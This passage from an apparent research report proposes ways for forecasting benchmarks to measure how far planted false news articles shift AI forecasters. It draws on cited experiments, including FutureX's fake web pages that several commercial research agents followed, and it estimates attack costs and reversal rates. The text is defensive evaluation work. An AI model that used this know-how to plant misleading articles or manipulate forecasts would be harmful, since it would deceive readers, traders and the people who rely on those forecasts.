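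A signature proves who published an article, but not that the article is true. The fake Walmart release went out on a real newswire, and the Iranian campaign placed its articles in real outlets. If the list includes paid press-release services, an attacker would pay $310 to $620 per article, according to the earlier estimates. Excluding those services would force the attacker to persuade an editor or break into a publisher's systems, which would probably cost much more. It would also remove genuine company announcements and the small outlets that sometimes report a story first. An operator could measure how much this would hurt the forecasts by running the forecaster on past questions with and without those sources. This test requires no planted articles.

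## Reporting manipulation resistance next to accuracy in benchmarks

A benchmark that ranks forecasters only by accuracy can miss manipulation completely. In one of Zhang and Stadie's tests, planted articles determined the direction of most forecasts, yet average accuracy rose slightly. A benchmark could measure resistance to manipulation in a frozen archive, without publishing anything false, for about $1,400 in model fees per multi-agent system. It would also need to report how forecasters respond to genuine news.

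### Why average accuracy hides an attack

Zhang and Stadie compared stock forecasts with how the shares later moved. They split the questions by whether the shares moved in the planted article's direction, which the attacker could not have known in advance.

| Stock questions | Right direction, nothing planted | Right direction, one planted article |
|---|---|---|
| All 183 | 48% | 52% |
| 87 where the article proved wrong | 50% | 15% |
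| 96 where the article proved right | 46% | 86% |

The overall change is within the margin of error. The articles were right about half the time, so gains on those questions cancelled losses on the rest.

Two rates account for the 86%: the 82% reversal rate, and the 90.5% of already agreeing forecasts that stayed on the article's side. Where the article proved right, 45.6% of clean forecasts already agreed with it, so the expected accuracy under attack is

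0.456 × 0.905 + 0.544 × 0.822 ≈ 0.86

Accuracy under attack therefore depends mainly on how often the attacker is right. If *h* is the share of planted articles that prove right, then

accuracy under attack ≈ 0.86*h* + 0.15(1 − *h*)

An attacker who is right a quarter of the time would lower accuracy to about 33%, and one who is right three quarters of the time would raise it to about 68%. The forecaster is equally easy to manipulate in both cases.

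The same pattern appeared on ForecastBench's share-price questions. Average accuracy went from 55% to 56%, but accuracy on the questions where the article proved wrong fell from 51% to 27%. Splitting the questions this way also shows whether a defence helps. The fall of about 25 points disappeared when the passage filter was on.

Brier scores can mislead in the same way. Lu and Zhang scored their forecasters with five planted articles and three ways of choosing the attacker's side:

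| Articles added | Brier score, calibrated Qwen | Brier score, standard Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.184 | 0.250 |
| Five neutral | 0.227 | 0.272 |
| Five planted, attacker wants "yes" | 0.432 | 0.451 |
| Five planted, attacker opposes the clean forecast | 0.372 | 0.346 |
| Five planted, attacker wants "no" | 0.177 | 0.217 |

Attacks towards "no" made both forecasters more accurate, because 85% of the questions resolved "no" and the clean forecasts were too high on average. But the attacks still shifted the calibrated forecaster's forecasts by about 0.15 in the attacker's direction, after subtracting the effect of neutral articles.

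A short formula shows why the side matters so much. If every forecast moves by the same amount δ,

change in Brier score = δ² + 2δ(p̄ − ō)

where p̄ is the average clean forecast and ō is the share of questions that resolve "yes". For the calibrated forecaster, p̄ was 0.39 and ō was 0.15. The attack towards "yes" raised forecasts by 0.29 on average, so the formula predicts that the score will worsen by 0.22. It worsened by 0.25. The attack towards "no" lowered forecasts by 0.077, for a predicted improvement of 0.03. The actual improvement was only 0.007, probably because some of the largest shifts fell on questions that resolved "yes".

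A benchmark that publishes a score under attack therefore has to state how it chose the attacker's side. Choosing at random, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no", prevents a forecaster's existing bias from making the attack look harmless or even useful. Always choosing the side that turned out to be wrong comes close to the worst case for accuracy. The organiser of a backtest can do this because they know the outcomes. A real attacker does not know them, so the benchmark should label the result as a worst case. The directional shift avoids most of this difficulty because it does not depend on the outcome.

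### Where the test could run

Planting an article on the live web would deceive readers and could affect every other forecaster that searches for the subject. It would also make a poor experiment, because once the article is public, nobody can run the same question without it. A comparison with the previous day's forecasts would reflect a day of real news as well as the article. On questions with a prediction market, traders might believe the article, and the distorted price would then reach forecasters that never saw it.

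A frozen archive solves these problems, and several forecasting benchmarks already have one. Wang and colleagues' FABench searches its news archive and 684 Wikipedia pages with keyword matching and a fixed set of ranking rules, so the same query returns the same results in every run. The standard setting takes half of each result list from the live web, so the cleanest test would use FABench's archive-only setting. The search removes duplicates, which might include some copies of a planted article.

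*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive of 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources. Agents work through about three months of news one day at a time and can revise their forecasts on 330 questions as new articles arrive. This setup could be used to measure how long a false report keeps affecting a forecast, which neither of the main planted-article experiments did. The agents also keep notes, and Goel and colleagues found cases where a model treated its own earlier reasoning as established fact. A planted claim might therefore remain in an agent's notes after the article is gone.

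FutureSim is less practical for this purpose because each agent handles all 330 questions in one long run, so an article planted for one question can affect the forecasts for others. Testing each article separately would require hundreds of runs, and a single run by GPT 5.5 used 12.4 million tokens. The experimenter would probably have to plant articles for many questions at once and leave other questions untouched to check for spillover.

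The archive of Bench to the Future 2, from the forecasting company FutureSearch, holds 15 million documents for 1,417 questions. Its search tool sends each query to live Google search and removes any page that is not in the archive. Adding a planted article to the archive would have no effect, because Google can't return an article that nobody has published. An experimenter could run a forced placement test by inserting the article into the results by hand, but measuring exposure would require a different search tool.

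| Benchmark | Archive | Questions | Forced placement | Own retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABench | 20.1 million news captures | 287 | possible | possible in the archive-only setting |
| FutureSim | 7.36 million articles | 330 | possible | possible, but questions share a run |
| Bench to the Future 2 | 15 million documents | 1,417 | possible | needs a different search tool |

None of these benchmarks was built to test planted articles, so the last two columns are inferences from how their search tools work.

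An alternative is to filter the live web. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, placed a language model between the agent and the web to remove anything published after the forecast date. Five models scored 48 to 69 out of 100 on past questions without the filter, largely because they could look up the answers, and 23 to 35 with it. The same setup would suit an experimenter who wants to add planted articles, because those articles would compete with real pages for the agent's attention.

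The filter is given the correct answer and removes pages that strongly imply it. If it also screened the planted articles, it would tend to remove those that support the true outcome and keep those that support the false one, so the experimenter would have to add the articles after filtering.

All these tests require control over what the forecaster's search returns. Entrants to ForecastBench and FutureEval run their own systems and send in only their forecasts, so the organisers can't add an article to the search results. Measuring resistance would require entrants to connect their systems to the organisers' search tool for a separate round. The result would apply to the system with that tool, not with its usual one. A company whose main advantage is its private search might refuse. The leaderboard should then mark that company's resistance columns as untested instead of leaving the company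 out.

### FutureX's test with fake websites

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a small scale in *FutureX*, a live forecasting benchmark. They wrote false web pages to support unlikely answers to five questions, such as who would win the 2026 Formula 1 championship, and tested four commercial research agents. The agents from OpenAI, Doubao and Qwen followed the false page in all five cases, even though they also read other sources. Google's Gemini followed none of the false pages and refused to cite them.

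Zeng and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have used Google's information about website reliability. If so, that information did not fully protect Gemini, because the Gemini app repeated Thomas Germain's false hot-dog ranking about seven months later.

The test is weak evidence of what an attacker would need in practice. A new page was unlikely to appear in search results, so the researchers put its address in the question and described it as breaking news. They also revised a page when an agent resisted it. An attacker who can only publish pages can do neither. With five questions, success on all of them is compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%, and success on none with a rate as high as 52%. The agents gave answers instead of probabilities, so the test can't measure how far a forecast moved.

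The test also shows why an archive is preferable. Its pages were on a public website, and one was about a real ceasefire breaking down. Zeng and colleagues report the test in a separate part of their paper, and it does not affect any model's FutureX score.

### What leaderboards publish now

None of the main live leaderboards appears to publish a measure of manipulation resistance. The research group Epoch AI describes ForecastBench as reporting an overall score and separate scores for market and dataset questions, all of which measure accuracy. FutureEval's bot tournaments use a peer score, which compares each forecaster with all the others on the same question. Wang and colleagues compare seven earlier benchmarks, including ForecastBench, Prophet Arena and FutureX, on properties such as how quickly they give scores and whether they measure calibration, but manipulation is not one of those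 properties. This is only weak evidence that Prophet Arena doesn't measure it, since such a comparison can leave things out.

Adding manipulation resistance to leaderboards would extend an existing practice, because they already publish more than one number. FutureSearch lists calibration beside the Brier score for Bench to the Future 2. For the third edition, it plots accuracy against cost and marks the systems that no other system beats on both.

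Benchmarks in other areas already report manipulation resistance next to performance. AgentDojo, published in 2024, tests whether instructions hidden in emails and other data can take over an AI agent. It reports how many of the user's tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attack succeeds. Performance under attack is harder to interpret for a forecaster. An AgentDojo attacker wants something the user did not ask for, while a planted article may push the forecast towards what later happens and so make it more accurate.

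RobustBench lists the ordinary accuracy of image classifiers next to their accuracy after an attacker has made small changes to each image. It limits the size of the changes, so attackers have the same powers against every model. The equivalent for a forecaster would be a stated number of planted articles in a stated archive. It is hard to compare two systems by how many articles it takes to reverse their forecasts if one searches 3,000 passages and the other searches 20 million.

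Paleka and colleagues (2024) developed a second score for AI forecasters that measures consistency. They ask related questions, such as whether an event will happen and whether it will not, and check whether the probabilities fit together. Neither this check nor directional shift requires outcomes, so a benchmark could measure both on the day it issues the questions. But consistency can't replace directional shift. A forecaster misled by a false bankruptcy report might give bankruptcy a probability of 0.95 and survival 0.05, and it would pass the consistency check despite being badly wrong because the two probabilities add up to 1.

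### An example leaderboard

The table below compares three invented systems and two constant forecasts. As in Lu and Zhang's sample, 15% of the questions resolve "yes". The column for no planted articles shows the noise floor. To measure the response to genuine news, the organiser adds a decisive genuine report to the archive and records the average shift towards the side it supports.

| System | Clean Brier score | Reversal, 0 articles | Reversal, 1 article | Reversal, 4 articles | Reversal, 16 articles | Smallest tested number for a 0.10 shift | Response to genuine news |
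|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: searches widely, no defence | 0.110 | 9% | 55% | 64% | 78% | 1 | 0.30 |
| B: searches widely, with defences | 0.120 | 8% | 11% | 14% | 30% | 16 | 0.20 |
| C: makes little use of what it finds | 0.135 | 6% | 7% | 8% | 9% | more than 16 | 0.03 |
| Always answers 0.5 | 0.250 | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined | more than 16 | 0.00 |
| Always answers 0.15 | 0.128 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | more than 16 | 0.00 |

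A leaderboard that showed only accuracy would rank System A first, even though a single article can reverse more than half of its forecasts that oppose the attacker. Lu and Zhang report a real case of this problem, in which the better-calibrated forecaster was also easier to move.

Ranking forecasters by resistance alone is no better. No number of articles can move a forecaster that always answers 0.5, but its Brier score shows that it is useless. Its reversal rate is undefined because 0.5 is on neither side of the question, and a poorly written scoring program might record that as 0%.

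The forecaster that always answers 0.15 is harder to dismiss. It beats System C on accuracy, as it beat all of Lu and Zhang's forecasters, and planted content can't shift it either. A table with only accuracy and manipulation resistance would therefore rank it above System C, which reads the news. Only the last column shows that it would give the same answer even if the event had been officially announced that morning.

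Market prices create a similar problem. Prices on the forecast date scored 0.074 on Lu and Zhang's questions, far better than any of their forecasters. A system that copied the price would look very accurate and completely resistant to planted articles without doing any forecasting of its own. FABench blocks pages from known prediction-market sites, and a resistance test should do the same. ForecastBench supplies the price for its market questions, so a resistance round there would have to withhold the price or report price-copying systems separately.

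The genuine reports in the response column should be as decisive as the planted ones. Reports of official decisions published shortly before the forecast date would be suitable. The organiser would remove all coverage of each decision for the clean run, then restore one report for the comparison. The response can differ substantially between systems. When Zhang and Stadie divided their archive into eight parts, the response to a new genuine article fell by about a third.

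System B is slightly less accurate than System A and responds less to real news, but an attacker needs 16 articles to shift its forecast by 0.10, compared with one article for System A. An investment firm that keeps its questions private might prefer A, while a platform that publishes its questions and pays out money on the answers has more reason to choose B.

### Separate columns or one score

A single score would be easier to rank, and there is a reasonable way to calculate one. If attackers target a share *a* of the questions, the expected Brier score is

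(1 − *a*) × clean score + *a* × score under attack

Suppose that attacks with a randomly chosen side raise System A's score from 0.110 to 0.350 and System B's from 0.120 to 0.160. Their expected scores are equal when *a* is 5%. System A is better below that share, and System B is better above it.

Nobody knows the right value of *a*, and it must vary widely between a closely watched election market and a bank's internal question about shipping costs. An organiser who built one value into the ranking would be choosing it for every user. The score under attack also depends on how the organiser chose the attacker's side, so two benchmarks could give the same system different composite scores.

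ForecastBench's overall score already shows how much such weights matter. Good Judgment points out that the score gives the market and dataset question sets equal weight. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions therefore count as much as their 521 dataset questions. FutureX gives its hardest questions 40% of the total and its easiest 10%. Both choices are defensible, but readers who look only at the ranking won't notice them.

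With separate columns, however, developers may compete on the one that determines the ranking and ignore the others. A leaderboard could keep accuracy as its main ranking and let users sort by resistance or set their own value of *a*. It could also require a minimum response to genuine news before ranking a system on resistance, which would exclude the constant forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026) introduced the Brier Index as ForecastBench's main figure, and the institute kept the original Brier scores on another page. Resistance should be more prominent than those scores, because the Brier Index and the Brier score give the same ranking, while resistance may give a very different one.

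### Fixed, hidden and adaptive attacks

A fixed set of planted articles exposes every system to the same attack, so the scores are comparable and other researchers can check them. But developers can learn to recognise the articles. Detectors of machine-written text caught Lu and Zhang's standard articles but few of Zhang and Stadie's market articles, so a benchmark that used only the first kind would reward a filter that might fail against the second. A good fixed set would use articles written by several language models, include both wholly invented events and small changes to genuine reports, and frame each event in different ways.

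Hiding the planted articles until after the test makes it harder for developers to prepare for them. Hiding them is difficult if the archive is public, because a developer can compare the search results with the published copy and infer that any article missing from it was planted. The organiser could prevent this by also withholding some genuine articles from the public copy. A missing article could then be either planted or genuine, and the withheld genuine articles could serve as controls.

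A hidden set requires entrants to trust that the organiser did not change the articles to hurt a particular system. A method used in *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) would help. Forecasters first publish a short code calculated from their forecasts and a secret value. When they later reveal both, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the forecasts have not changed. An organiser could similarly publish a code for the planted articles before the test and reveal the articles to auditors afterwards.

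The set would also need regular replacement. Entrants can record everything their systems read, so a hidden article may no longer be secret after one round. The questions also go out of date, because later models learn the outcomes in training. FABench can generate new questions for any past date that its news archive covers, but somebody would have to write and check new planted articles for each set.

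An adaptive attack changes the articles to suit the system under test. It gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could do, but it makes comparisons harder, since a system may look weak only because the testers spent longer on it. The testers should set the same limit on attempts or spending for every system and publish it. They could reasonably use the fixed set for all entrants and reserve the adaptive test for those that do well on it. If the adaptive attack needs fewer articles than the fixed set, the leaderboard should show the lower number.

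Releasing the planted articles would help other researchers repeat the test, but it would also put convincing false news about real companies and elections on the internet. Search engines and news crawlers could collect the articles, which might then appear in later archives as if they were genuine. Lu and Zhang published their code and a version of the test without planted articles. Zhang and Stadie share their articles only with researchers who sign an agreement, and plan to release their instructions, settings and results.

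Controlled access seems the better model for a benchmark. Organisers could publish the results for each question and a description of the article types, and give the full articles to researchers who agree not to repost them. They could also publish a few articles about invented companies so readers can judge the quality. Lu and Zhang argue that secrecy would not make the attack more expensive, because it requires only the ability to publish text. That is a good reason to publish the method, but putting thousands of false reports online would still do harm.

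### How many questions, and what they would cost

A benchmark needs the most questions when it has to detect differences in accuracy. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that about 350 resolved forecasts give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.02 improvement in Brier score over market prices, and that detecting a 0.01 improvement with the same probability takes about four times as many.

Shifts are easier to detect because they are larger. If shifts vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.20, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.10 is

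(2.8 × 0.20 / 0.10)² ≈ 31

The factor of 2.8 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. If the difference between two systems varies just as much from question to question, detecting an average gap of 0.05 takes about 125 questions.

Comparing reversal rates takes more questions. A benchmark needs about 290 eligible forecasts per system to tell a 20% rate from a 30% rate, if it treats the two samples as independent. When the attacker's side is chosen at random, about half of the clean forecasts will oppose it and be eligible, so the benchmark needs nearly 600 questions. FABench and FutureSim have about half that many, although FABench could generate another set for a different date. FutureSearch's third edition, with 2,015 yes-or-no questions, is large enough.

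A full test would run each system in nine conditions:

- two clean runs, to measure the noise floor
- one, four and sixteen planted articles
- one, four and sixteen neutral articles
- one decisive genuine report

The 600 questions require 5,400 forecasts per system. The table uses Zhang and Stadie's fees of $0.26 for a multi-agent forecast and $0.003 for a simple one.

| Test | Forecasts | Simple forecaster | Multi-agent forecaster |
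|---|---|---|---|
| Full: 600 questions, nine conditions | 5,400 | $16 | $1,404 |
| Full, with three runs of each forecast | 16,200 | $49 | $4,212 |
| Small: 300 questions, five conditions | 1,500 | $4.50 | $390 |

The small test uses two clean runs, one planted article, one neutral article and one genuine report. It can measure the average shift from a single article quite precisely, but not the shape of the cost curve.

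These estimates are consistent with the resources used in the published experiments. Zhang and Stadie paid $1,150 in model fees for all their stock questions, which took about 113,000 calls to their forecasting systems, and about $600 for the prediction-market questions. Lu and Zhang's whole study used roughly 90 hours on a single graphics processor. Stronger models would cost more. In FutureSearch's separate benchmark of web research, the highest-scoring agent cost $0.53 per task. At that price, the full test would cost about $2,900.

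Preparing the articles could cost more than running the forecasters. Sixteen planted and sixteen neutral articles for each of 600 questions make 19,200 articles. At the earlier estimate of one cent each, a language model could write them for about $190. Having a person spend five minutes checking each one, at $30 an hour, would cost $48,000.

The articles need some checking. For their later prediction-market questions, Zhang and Stadie had 230 articles drafted and approved only 188. They later found that three of the approved articles named someone who no longer held office and one stated the outcome. Removing the affected questions changed the reversal rate by less than a percentage point, which suggests that a few mistakes do little harm. An organiser could therefore have people check one planted and one neutral article per question, at a cost of about $3,000 shared among all entrants,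 and use software to check that the other versions report the same events.
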